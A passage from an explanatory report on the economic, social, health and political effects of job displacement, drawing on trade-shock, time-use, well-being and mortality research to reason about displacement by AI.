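Both research teams agree that outcomes varied with local education. The North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary commuting zones in North Carolina were both among the most exposed 5% in the country. In 2000, 43% of working-age adults in the Hickory area had a manufacturing job and 16% had a bachelor's degree. In the Raleigh area, 17% worked in manufacturing and 34% had a degree.

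In the 2021 study, Autor and colleagues divided the country into places with above- and below-median shares of college graduates. In the places with fewer graduates, each extra point of import exposure lowered the share of adults working in manufacturing by 1.7 percentage points and the overall employment rate by 2.5 points. Overall employment fell by more than manufacturing employment, which suggests that shops and other local businesses also lost jobs. Population did not fall in response, so most of the people without work were still living there.

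In the more-educated places, the overall employment rate did not fall much at first, and after about 15 years it was higher than in similar places with less exposure. Part of that improvement came from people moving away, because the employment rate rises if those who leave don't have jobs. Each extra point of exposure reduced the working-age population by about 9% compared with similar places. This migration was roughly what textbooks predict, but exposure led to hardly any migration out of the places where people most needed other work.

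Bloom and colleagues found the same divide using different data and a different measure of exposure, which makes the finding more convincing. Workplaces that switched from manufacturing to services were almost all in areas with many graduates. In less-educated areas that relied heavily on manufacturing, new service jobs barely made up for the losses. From 1997 to 2007, employment grew about 1 percentage point a year faster in the more-educated areas. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the China shock explains half of that gap.

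It is less clear that the graduates themselves made the difference. Places with many graduates also tend to be larger and to have a wider mix of industries, either of which could help displaced workers find other work. When Autor and colleagues divided places by how heavily they relied on a few industries, the more specialized ones seemed to do worse, but for most years the gap could have been due to chance.

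## How people without jobs spend their time

Employment rates show how many people in a declining place have stopped working, but not what they do with their time. How they spend it matters for forecasting well-being, because a man who left the labor force to raise his grandchildren is in a different position from one who watches television alone all day. It may also matter for forecasting employment, because some economists argue that better home entertainment is one reason young men work less.

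### How a time diary works

The main source is the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the Census Bureau has conducted for the Bureau of Labor Statistics since 2003. An interviewer telephones one person and goes through the previous day with them in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The person says how long each activity lasted and, except for sleep and personal care, where they were and who was with them. The times must add up to 24 hours, so a person who overstates one activity has to understate another. Apart from some questions about child care, the survey records only the main activity at any moment. If Dana, the displaced claims processor, watches television while texting a friend, the survey will usually record only the television.

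The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) draws its sample from households that have finished their eighth and last CPS interview. The Census Bureau picks one person aged 15 or over from each household and interviews them once, two to five months after that last CPS interview. Dana's household would leave the CPS in June of the second year, so the call could come between August and November, more than a year after Dana's last job application.

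The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) interviews few prime-age men who are outside the labor force. *How Americans spend their time* (Lutz, 2025) reports that interviewers reached about 7,700 people in 2024 and about 6,100 in 2025, when a government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks. Roughly 7 million prime-age men are outside the labor force, or 2.5% of the adult population, so a sample of 6,100 should include about 150 of them. Half of those 150 describe a Saturday or Sunday, because the survey oversamples weekends. If these men's daily leisure has a standard deviation of four hours (an assumption), their average for one year has a margin of error of nearly 40 minutes. The survey is close to useless for studying displaced workers, because a year of interviews would reach only about a dozen of the roughly 520,000 long-tenured displaced workers who were outside the labor force in January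 2026.

### What men without jobs do all day

The survey's published tables compare people who have jobs with everyone who doesn't, including retirees. Comparing employed and jobless men who live with a child under 18 leaves out most retirees, because these men are mostly of working age.

| Hours per day, 2025 | Employed men living with a child | Jobless men living with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work and job search | 5.8 | 0.3 |
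| Sleep | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Housework, cooking and repairs | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Care of household members | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| All leisure and sports | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Television (part of leisure) | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Socializing (part of leisure) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The jobless men worked 5.5 hours less. They spent more than half of that time on leisure, about a fifth on sleep, and about a sixth on housework and care.

Separating men who are looking for work from men who aren't requires several years of time-use diaries. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Do Prime-Age 'NILF' Men Do All Day?*, which Eberstadt wrote with Evan Abramsky, pooled diaries from 2015 to 2019. Its annual totals imply that prime-age men who weren't working, looking for work or studying had about 7.4 hours of leisure a day, compared with about 6.2 for unemployed men and about 3.6 for employed men. The first group spent over five hours a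 day in front of screens, at least 50 minutes more than unemployed men and well over twice as long as employed men.

Men outside the labor force did less unpaid work than men who were looking for a job. Brookings' *Caregiving, labor, job search, and leisure*, which covers 2013 to 2018 and excludes students, found that men outside the labor force spent 2.8 hours a day on housework, care and other unpaid work. Unemployed men spent 3.4 hours, plus about an hour on job search. Women outside the labor force spent 6 hours on unpaid work, which suggests that "detached" is a poor description of many of them.

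Eberstadt and Abramsky think these diaries show alienation, and treat them as a warning against paying people a basic income. Brookings places more emphasis on health, because most of the men who aren't students probably have an illness or disability that keeps them from working. The health explanation seems at least as good. Krueger found that many of these men were in enough pain to need daily medication, and a man in that much pain may watch television for five hours because he can't do much else.

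Younger men's diaries look similar but include more gaming. In *How NEETs spend their time*, O'Rourke (2026) analyzed people aged 16 to 24 who were not in work, education or training between 2021 and 2024. The men had 7.8 hours of leisure a day and the women 5.5, and gaming accounted for nearly all of the difference. The men also spent 7.8 hours a day alone, compared with 5.6 for other young men and 4.6 for the women. The comparison with other young men overstates the gap somewhat, because O'Rourke left out time at work, when men with jobs may also be alone. The comparison with the women avoids this problem because they had no jobs either, but many of them had small children with them.

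### Where lost work hours went in the Great Recession

People without jobs differ from people with jobs in health, age and much else, so comparing their time diaries doesn't show how losing work changes a person's day. *Time Use during the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013) compared US states instead, using a survey that covered about 13,000 people a year at the time.

A simple comparison of the years before and after 2008 would have been misleading, because Americans were already doing less housework and taking more leisure each year. In the invented example below, housework would have fallen by half an hour a week in both states even without a recession, and people spend 30% of any lost work time on housework.

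| Change in weekly hours | Hard-hit state | Mildly hit state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | −3.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Housework | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

The state that lost 2.0 more hours of paid work gained 0.6 more hours of housework, so 30% of the lost time went into housework. Averaging the two states would give the wrong answer, 5%, because paid work fell by an average of 2 hours and housework rose by only 0.1.

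In the real data, the simple comparison put about 80% of lost work time into leisure and almost none into unpaid work at home. The comparison between states put about 50% into leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30% into unpaid work at home. Job search took only 2% to 6%. An earlier version, *Time Use During Recessions* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2011), found that cooking, cleaning and laundry took about 13% of the lost hours, shopping 8%, home repairs 7%, child care 6%, and looking after other adults 4%. Another 12% went to people's own health care, education and civic activities.

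These results are more encouraging than the diaries of jobless men, partly because they include women and people who kept a job but worked fewer hours. Expecting to return to work may also matter. The 2011 paper cites research by Michael Burda and Daniel Hamermesh on 2003 to 2006, which found that unemployed people spent little of their extra time on housework, but that residents of places where unemployment was temporarily high spent about 75% of their lost work time on it. A forecaster could use the recession shares for the first months after a wave of layoffs, but not for people who have been out of work for years.

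### Better games and the wage at which men will work

In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020) asked whether better leisure options lead people to work less. Between 2004–2007 and 2014–2017, men aged 21 to 30 cut their paid work by 1.8 hours a week. Their leisure rose by 2.3 hours and their recreational computer time by 2.7 hours, mostly gaming, while they watched less television. Men aged 31 to 55 spent no more time on computers than before.

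Young men may have played more because games improved, or because they had more free time for some other reason. To separate the two explanations, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how people divide extra free time between activities. They grouped people by education, industry and region, and looked at how each group's activities changed when its total leisure changed, often because jobs had disappeared. When young men's leisure rose by 1%, their computer time rose by about 2.5%, while their time spent on sleep, meals and personal care rose by only about 0.8%. They call computer use a "leisure luxury" for young men because its share of their leisure grows as they get more leisure, just as the share of income people spend on luxury goods grows as they get richer.

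The rest of the calculation has four steps, with changes in logarithms, which make the rise in computer time look smaller than the ordinary figure of over 80%:

1. Time on sleep, meals and personal care rose 6.7%. Computer time responds 3.3 times as strongly to extra leisure, so extra leisure alone would have raised it by 22%.
2. Computer time actually rose 60%. The paper attributes the other 38% to better games and computers.
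3. Computing took up 7.8% of young men's leisure. Multiplying 7.8% by 38% and dividing by 1.19, a measure of how strongly leisure responds to the value of time, gives a 2.5% rise in the value of an hour of free time.
4. Estimates from other research imply that working hours fall by 0.86% when the value of free time rises by 1%, so hours fall by 2.2%.

Better games raise a man's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which he will take a job. If his was $15.00 an hour, it rises to about $15.38. He now turns down a job at $15.20 that he would have taken before, but he still accepts one at $20. Better games therefore mainly affect men whose best offer was barely above their original reservation wage.

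The 2.2% is nearly half of the 4.5% fall in young men's working hours, and nearly three-quarters of the difference between that fall and the smaller one among older men. Much of it comes from men working shorter hours rather than not working at all. Whether people work at all accounts for 0.32 of the 0.86, which implies about 0.8% fewer young men in work, or a fall of 0.7 percentage points in the share who have a job. The share without a job rose by 2.8 points, so by this calculation better games explain about a quarter of the rise.

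### How far to trust the estimate

Young men's working hours fell by about 10% in the Great Recession, while their computer time rose by an hour a week. By the same calculation, better games account for only about a tenth of that fall, so the method does not simply treat any increase in gaming as a cause of joblessness.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The 2.2% estimate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.4% to 4%. Other reasonable values for the model's parameters give estimates from 1.5% to 5.2%. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues' 2017 version put the effect at 1.5% to 3.0%, or 38% to 79% of the gap with older men.

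A more basic objection is that the model treats any general shift in taste toward games as an improvement in games. If young men played more because they had fewer friends nearby or had lost hope of a decent job, the model would attribute the extra play to better technology. The estimates of games' share of the decline in hours also assume that employers would hire any number of young men at the going wage. If they wouldn't, wages would rise as young men worked less, which would draw some back and make the fall in hours smaller. Wages grew slowly over these years, which suggests that demand for young men's work was weak too.

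Games also can't explain much of the longer decline in men's participation, which began decades earlier and includes men in their forties and fifties who hardly play. They don't explain why participation fell less in other rich countries, where young men could buy the same consoles.

### Whether leisure caused the joblessness or filled the time

The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) interviews each person only once, so researchers can't use it to compare the same man's days before and after a layoff. From one diary, they can't tell whether he quit because he preferred gaming or took up gaming after 50 rejected applications.

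Both could also be true of the same man. Aguiar and colleagues note that their model leaves out habit. A man who loses his job in a recession may play more video games, get better at them and enjoy them more, and then need a higher wage to go back when employers are hiring again. Leisure that at first only filled his time would then help keep him out of work.

The activity tables also don't measure enjoyment. The model assumes that people choose whatever they value most, but eight hours of "leisure" may be pleasant, dull or a way to avoid thinking about work. Surveys of mood and life satisfaction are better evidence of enjoyment.

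### AI-made entertainment and companionship

The gaming estimate predates AI-made entertainment, so only its logic can carry over. In the model, better leisure raises the reservation wage when people can do a lot of the activity without tiring of it. If they tire of it quickly, an improvement satisfies them sooner and makes further free time worth less. Putting the paper's estimates for young men into its formula shows what a 10% improvement in each activity would do:

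| Activity | Response to 1% more leisure | Change in reservation wage |
|---|---|---|
| Games and recreational computing | 2.5% | +1.3% |
| Television and films | 1.2% | +0.9% |
| Socializing | 0.5% | −0.5% |

Better video could thus matter almost as much as better games, because young men spend much more time watching it. However, the sign for television is uncertain, and turns negative under the lowest parameter value the paper tests. For AI companions, the prediction depends on how people use them. They might leave people slightly more willing to work if a conversation with one satisfies the need for company as an evening with friends does, but would make people less willing if they use it for hours on end like a game.

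Lower prices probably matter less than higher quality. Households spent an average of about $464 a year (in 2009 dollars) on computers and games between 2004 and 2014, so entertainment was already cheap for someone out of work.

For most displaced workers, any such effect would be small compared with the loss of pay. In the model, a 2.5% rise in the reservation wage has the same effect as a 2.5% pay cut, and a displaced worker's best offer may be 20% below the old wage. Older workers also play few games. People aged 55 to 64 averaged only 16 minutes a day on games and recreational computing in 2025, compared with three hours on television. The gaming result is most relevant to people in their twenties whose first job offers are poor, especially if they can live with their parents.

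The American Time Use Survey would be slow to show a shift toward AI companionship. Its published tables have no category for talking to an AI system, and it counts only in-person contact as "socializing", so the shift would appear only as less socializing and more computer use. Both trends were already under way. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of people who socialized on an average day fell from 38% to 30%, and time spent on games and recreational computing rose from 25 to 37 minutes.

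## Whether people miss the income or the work

If displaced workers mainly miss the pay, a government could undo most of the harm by giving them money. If they also miss the work, replacing their salary would not be enough, and a forecast that counted only lost income would understate the harm.

Whether people miss the income or the work depends partly on what researchers measure, because losing a job can change one outcome a great deal and another hardly at all. Life satisfaction is a person's judgment of their life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Mood is how a person feels at a given moment. Meaning is the sense that what one does matters, especially to other people. Health includes mental and physical illness and the risk of dying.

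### Unhappy with life but not with the day

The clearest example comes from Germany. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Each person divided the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or a bus ride, and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they had felt four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions during each. The mood score for an episode is the average pleasant rating minus the average unpleasant one. The score for the day weights each activity by the time it took:

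mood for the day = Σ*ⱼ* (share of waking time spent on activity *j*) × (mood during activity *j*)

| | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Mood over the whole day (−10 to 10) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Mood while socializing | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Mood while eating | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Mood while watching television | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Mood while working | 2.7 | – |
| Mood while looking for work | 2.8 | 0.8 |

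Unemployed people were far less satisfied with their lives than employed people, and they felt worse during almost every activity. Yet the two groups had the same average mood over the day, because employed people's mood was lowest at work, where the unemployed spent no time. Knabe and colleagues calculated that employed people's mood would fall by 0.45 points if they kept their schedules but felt as the unemployed do outside work. Switching to the schedules of the unemployed would then raise it by 0.46 points. On Sundays, when few people work, the employed were in a better mood.

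Knabe and colleagues suggest that unemployed people get used to days without a job but still believe they ought to have one, and remember this when an interviewer asks about their life as a whole. Money could also explain some of the gap in life satisfaction, since the unemployed had household incomes of about €890 a month and the employed about €2,970. Only 15% of the unemployed people approached agreed to take part, and the most miserable may have refused.

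British data from 2014 and 2015 support part of the result. In *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, Hoang and Knabe (2021) also found that work was among the least enjoyable parts of the day and that unemployed people spent more time on activities they enjoyed. But they found no clear sign that unemployed people felt worse than employed people during the same activities. So it seems that a survey of daily mood could miss most of the harm from displacement, while a survey of life satisfaction would probably detect it.

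### What Marienthal lost besides wages

The best-known account of what a job provides apart from pay comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna whose textile factory closed in 1929. When researchers arrived more than two years later, about three-quarters of the families depended on unemployment relief, and incomes averaged a quarter of normal wages.

In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel called the unemployed men's free time a "tragic gift". Loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. From a hidden window, the researchers counted how often people stopped while walking along the main street. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with about one in six of the women. The men's time sheets had long gaps, and one man described an hour of his morning with "In the meantime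 midday comes around."

The women still had households to run, which kept their days structured. But many wanted to go back to the factory, even though they remembered doing housework half the night after a shift. Several said money was not the only reason. One 29-year-old said that, stuck at home, "one isn't really alive".

Marie Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory. She argued that besides pay, a job provides five things that people don't take the job to get, which she called latent functions: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in some collective purpose, social status, and a reason to be active. Hobbies and volunteering can supply some of these, but in her view they rarely supply enough of them, or supply them regularly enough, to replace a job.

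*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled the studies that have tested this theory. Employed people reported more of all five than unemployed people did. Each of the five predicted mental health even after adjusting for the others and for money, and the five plus money explained 19% of the differences in mental health between people. These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way, since a depressed person is likely to see fewer people and do less.

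Marienthal can't show how much of the harm came from lost income. The researchers sorted families by attitude, from "unbroken" to "apathetic", and the categories followed income closely. The unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per person (counting each child as a fraction of an adult), while the broken ones had between 19 and 25. Families might have coped much better with losing the factory if they had kept their full pay.

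### If Dana's pay were fully replaced

Suppose the government paid Dana, the displaced claims processor, the same monthly salary the insurer did, with no conditions, until retirement age. If Dana worked only for the money, Dana would be clearly better off, with the same income and 40 more free hours a week. If Jahoda was right, Dana would still be worse off than when employed.

For *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-Work Time* (2019), Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants in a real hiring process in the United States choices between jobs with different hours and wages. From these choices, they estimated that the free time a full-time job takes up is worth roughly 60% of the job's after-tax pay. By this estimate, a worker who takes home $3,600 a month would value that time at about $2,160. Losing the job without compensation would leave the worker the equivalent of about $1,440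 a month worse off, and losing it with the pay fully replaced would leave them about $2,160 a month better off.

That estimate includes what the applicants expected to like or dislike about working. But they were choosing between jobs, and nobody had just told them that they were no longer needed. People may also misjudge how they would feel after a year at home.

Lottery winners show what people do when they no longer need all of their pay. In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners' annual earnings fell by about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $1 million earned roughly $10,000 less a year. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2023) found a much larger response among American winners, whose earnings fell by about 50 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. Even the American figure suggests that many people keep working when they could afford to work much less.

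Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Life satisfaction is also what falls most among the unemployed, so money could presumably offset some of that fall. But the winners had gained money without losing anything, and those who stopped working had chosen to.

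Retirees come closer to Dana's case, because they have an income and no job. In the meta-analysis, Paul and colleagues found that retirees lacked the five latent functions almost as much as unemployed people did, but were less short of money. Retirement doesn't make most people miserable, as it would if the latent functions were all that mattered.

This may be partly because people don't expect retirees to have jobs. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb tested this in *Changing Identity* (2014) by following Germans as they retired. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied as before. Those who had been unemployed became considerably more satisfied, although their days and incomes had changed little. Paul and Batinic (2009), in *The need for work*, found a similar pattern in a German survey, where retirees, students and homemakers reported about as much social status as employed people. Dana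 might therefore feel better simply from starting to answer "retired" when asked about work, but a 35-year-old programmer couldn't give that answer very convincingly.

### Experiments with work and with cash

Only one experiment has directly compared paid work with the same amount of money without work. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One group got a part-time job for two months. They spent about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, walking around their part of the camp and recording what their neighbors were doing. A second group received the same pay for answering a weekly survey. The third received only a small fee for answering the survey.

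Compared with the third group, the job raised an index of psychological well-being by 0.21 points, and the cash raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. The index combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures. The job's effect on depression alone was nearly as large as the difference, before the experiment, between refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence and those who had not. After eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay, and most of these would have turned down about $2.50 for an easier activity to do it.

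The reasons differed somewhat from those Jahoda gave. Workers felt more valuable to their families, but Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that social contact or serving the community explained the benefit, and the job did not change how people spent the rest of the day.

This is good evidence that work can matter apart from pay, but we can infer little from it about how much work would matter to Dana. The refugees could not legally work, and 78% of them screened as depressed at the start. The job was also light, sociable and short. People may be willing to work seven or eight hours a week for free when they would otherwise sit idle, but not to work the last few hours of a 40-hour week for free. That would reconcile the refugees' answers with Mas and Pallais's estimate for full-time work.

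The second experiment took place in Marienthal itself. From 2020 to 2024, the Austrian employment service offered a job to everyone in the municipality who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier. The early starters scored 0.73 on a well-being scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for those still waiting, and reported more social recognition. Symptoms of anxiety and depression did not differ significantly, but with only about 20 survey responses per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

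The Austrian participants' income also rose, from about €890 to €1,280 a month on average, so the experiment measures the combined effect of a job and higher income, compared with unemployment on benefits. It does show that people who had been out of work for years wanted to return. Participation was voluntary, and nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory training turned it down, although the jobs paid only the minimum wage for the occupation. However, the organizers had tailored the jobs to each person's health, interests and available hours, which few employers would do.

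The largest recent American experiment varied people's income but not their access to work. Two nonprofits paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report that the larger payment lowered labor-force participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. They were happier than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied the same people and found no improvement in physical health, and none in mental health after the first year.

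A smaller trial in Stockton, California, had a more favorable result. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* reports that 131 residents who received $500 a month for two years had less mental distress than 200 who did not. The larger trial deserves more weight, but neither tests Dana's case, because the payments added to whatever people earned, while Dana's would replace lost earnings. Money that keeps a family from losing its house may do much more for well-being than the same amount added to a stable income.

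David Autor told Mounk, in *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, that nobody can "give someone back their injured self-esteem by writing them a check". The evidence fits a weaker claim, that replacing Dana's whole salary would probably prevent a good part of the fall in Dana's life satisfaction, but not all of it. How much remained would depend on whether Dana and the neighbors saw the payment as a pension or as welfare. No experiment has replaced the whole salary of workers who lost long-held jobs in a rich country, so any forecast of the percentage prevented would be a guess.

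### Deaths after a layoff

The most serious harm is to health. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked earnings records of men with long service at Pennsylvania firms in the 1970s and 1980s to death records through 2006. They compared men who left during mass layoffs with similar men who did not. In the year after displacement, the death rate was 50% to 100% higher than it would otherwise have been. Twenty years later it was still 10% to 15% higher. If the increase is permanent, a man displaced at 40 loses 1 to 1.5 years of life.

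These percentages apply to a small risk. If 3 in 1,000 men of a given age normally die in a year, doubling the rate means 3 more deaths per 1,000 displaced men. Deaths rose most among the men who lost the most earnings, which suggests that lost income was part of the cause.

Lost income is unlikely to be the whole cause of deaths after job loss, because death rates also rise in countries with more generous benefits. The bankruptcy study found that job loss in Norway raised men's death rate by about a third over six years. Eliason and Storrie's *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009) found a rise of 44% among Swedish men in the first four years after their workplace closed, and none among women. Deaths from suicide and alcohol roughly doubled for both sexes. An income benefit for workers displaced by AI might therefore prevent some deaths after job loss, but not all.

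Other studies compare places. In 2000 the United States permanently guaranteed low tariffs on Chinese goods, which had previously needed yearly renewal. Pierce and Schott, in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020), measured each county's exposure to the change by how much tariffs on its products would have risen without renewal. They then compared death rates in more and less exposed counties before and after the change. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure added about two to three overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. Suicides rose too, and white men accounted for most of the increase.

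Car plant closures had a larger effect. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2020) followed 112 manufacturing counties near car assembly plants from 1999 to 2016. Plants closed near 29 of them. Five years after a closure, opioid overdoses killed 8.6 more people per 100,000 each year than in counties whose plants stayed open, an increase of 85%. The rise was steepest among white men aged 18 to 34. Many of them were probably too young to have worked at the plant for long, so some of the deaths may reflect the loss of jobs that young men had expected to get.

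### The dispute over "deaths of despair"

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton coined the phrase "deaths of despair" for deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease. These deaths rose steeply from the late 1990s among white Americans without a college degree. Case and Deaton blame a decades-long loss of good jobs, which also weakened marriage, churches and unions. They do not claim that a fall in income in any one year explains the deaths.

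Critics think that the drugs themselves explain most of the rise. Christopher Ruhm, in *Drivers of the Fatal Drug Epidemic* (2019), compared counties whose economies had done better and worse since 1999, and attributed less than a tenth of the increase in drug deaths to changing economic conditions. Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2022) compared states by how easily doctors could prescribe opioids when the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996. Five states required doctors to fill out special forms, so the manufacturer marketed the drug less there, and overdose deaths grew much more slowly in those states for the next two decades. The forms can hardly have affected how much despair people felt, so the slower growth suggests that the supply of drugs mattered.

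The critics are probably right about the national total, but that doesn't refute the studies of layoffs and plant closures. A closure can make people more likely to misuse drugs, and how many of them die depends on which drugs are available. The Pennsylvania layoffs raised death rates well before the opioid epidemic. The car-plant figure combines the effects of job loss and an unusually deadly drug supply, so a forecaster should not apply it directly to AI.

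*Lives vs. Livelihoods* (2024), by Amy Finkelstein and colleagues, found that the Great Recession lowered the annual death rate by about 2.3%. Older people accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction, and cleaner air was one important reason for it. Deaths can rise among people who lose their jobs while falling overall, because cleaner air affects far more people than layoffs do. If AI replaced office workers while factories and traffic carried on as before, the same number of layoffs might come with a smaller drop in deaths.

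The type of job may also matter. In the interview with Mounk, Autor described newer work by Finkelstein in which manufacturing job losses from trade were associated with higher death rates among men below retirement age, while other job losses were not. He gave no figures, but suggested that factory jobs had been unusually well paid and steady for men without degrees. If the result holds, fewer deaths could follow the loss of office jobs than the factory studies imply.

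### Fewer marriages

In *How Young Americans' Declining Labor Force Participation Affects the Culture* (2026), an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Greszler says that a lack of work leads to fewer marriages. The best evidence for this comes from the China shock. In *When Work Disappears* (2019), Autor, Dorn and Hanson separated import competition in industries that mostly employed men from competition in industries that mostly employed women. Where men's jobs were hit, fewer young women married, fewer had children, and a larger share of mothers were unmarried. Competition in the industries that mostly employed women tended to have the opposite effect on marriage.

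Lost income is a poor explanation for why some couples divorce after a layoff. Charles and Stephens (2004), in *Job Displacement, Disability, and Divorce*, found that American couples were more likely to divorce after one of them was laid off, but not after one became disabled, although both events cost a family a lot of money. Divorce also did not rise after plant closings, when everyone loses their job and nobody can blame the worker. A layoff may change what one spouse thinks of the other. The American cash trial also gives little sign that income is the cause, since Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect of the payments on marriage or divorce.

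It is uncertain whether displacement by AI would make marriage more or less common. The finding on men's factory jobs could be misleading if AI mainly displaces clerical workers, most of whom are women.

### Whether it hurts less when many people are out of work

If part of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect, that part should be smaller where joblessness is common. Andrew Clark tested this in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), using seven years of interviews with the same British people and a standard questionnaire on mental distress. Unemployed people, especially men, were less distressed when regional unemployment was higher or when their partner was also out of work. The pattern held when Clark compared the same person in different years.

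High unemployment also made people with jobs feel worse, perhaps because they feared losing them. The gap in well-being between them and the unemployed can therefore narrow without anyone being better off.

Being surrounded by other unemployed people eases the distress of being out of work only to a degree. Nearly every family in Marienthal had someone out of work, and the village was still in a terrible state, though its poverty makes the comparison unfair. In the refugee camp, only 11% of the sample had worked in the previous month, so being idle is unlikely to have carried much stigma, yet a small job still improved people's mental health.

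Clark also found that the people whose well-being fell most when they became unemployed were the least likely to stay unemployed. Distress seems to push people to look for work. If AI made joblessness common enough to be normal, displaced workers might suffer less and search less, and more of them might leave the labor force for good. In that case, stable well-being scores among the jobless would not be good evidence that they will return to work.

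## How job loss has changed politics

Job loss can also change how a country is governed, which affects people who kept their jobs as well. Warnings about the politics of displacement often run together four different outcomes:

- voters replace the party in office, usually with another mainstream party
- voters turn to radical parties, which reject much of what the mainstream parties agree on
- people stop trusting parliaments, politicians or courts
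- riots or political violence break out, or democracy breaks down because a government stops holding fair elections

Voting a government out is a normal part of democracy, so evidence that job loss leads people to do it is little help in predicting whether they would support a coup.

The argument that job loss leads to political instability describes a sequence of events. People lose work, or fear they will. They blame the government, and if a new government doesn't help, they lose trust in the whole political system. More of them vote for radical candidates. Some of those candidates win power and weaken the courts or elections, or the losing side refuses to accept the result. Economists have good evidence for the steps up to voting, but the evidence for the later steps is thin.

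### Blaming the party in power

In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit found that local job losses reduced support for President Bush in 2004 more when foreign competition caused them. They reduced it less where the government had approved aid for more of the laid-off workers. But James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall (2015) found that through the 2008 election, members of Congress from districts exposed to Chinese imports were no more likely than other members to lose their seats, though they voted more often for trade protection.

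Voters may blame a government less readily for jobs lost to AI than for jobs lost to foreign competition. They reacted less to the other job losses Margalit studied, some of which were presumably due to automation.

### How Chinese imports changed Congress

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) applied the shift-share measure of import exposure to congressional elections from 2002 to 2016. Because congressional districts cut across commuting zones, the paper divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county and one district, and gave each piece the exposure of its commuting zone. It then compared districts at the 75th percentile of exposure with those at the 25th.

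Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed districts than in less exposed ones, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 23 points. The Republican share of the vote did not rise overall. Republicans seem to have gained votes in close districts and lost some in districts they were sure to win.

Conservative Republicans gained the most and moderate Democrats lost the most. But in counties where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, the same shock raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016. Contributions from left-wing donors also grew about 35% more in the more exposed districts, and those from right-wing donors about 23% more, while those from moderates did not clearly change.

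Most of the surge in imports was over by 2008, but the Republican gains in seats first appeared in 2010 and then lasted. Perhaps imports had little effect on who won elections until the recession made jobs scarcer, or until the Tea Party movement gave angry voters someone new to vote for.

### Imports, robots and the radical right in Europe

Support for radical parties is easier to measure in the many European countries that have several parties in parliament. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) studied 76 elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured how much Chinese imports per worker had grown in each region over the two years before an election, then compared regions within the same country and election. To isolate China's part in that growth, they used Chinese exports to the United States to predict European imports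 from China.

Radical-right parties won about 0.7 percentage points more of the vote in a region at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports than in one at the 25th. This is noticeable against their average share of 5%, though it would rarely change who governs. Public employees and service workers in exposed regions responded about as strongly as other voters, although Chinese goods did not directly threaten their jobs. People seem to vote on local conditions as well as their own experience, so a count of displaced workers would understate the number of votes affected.

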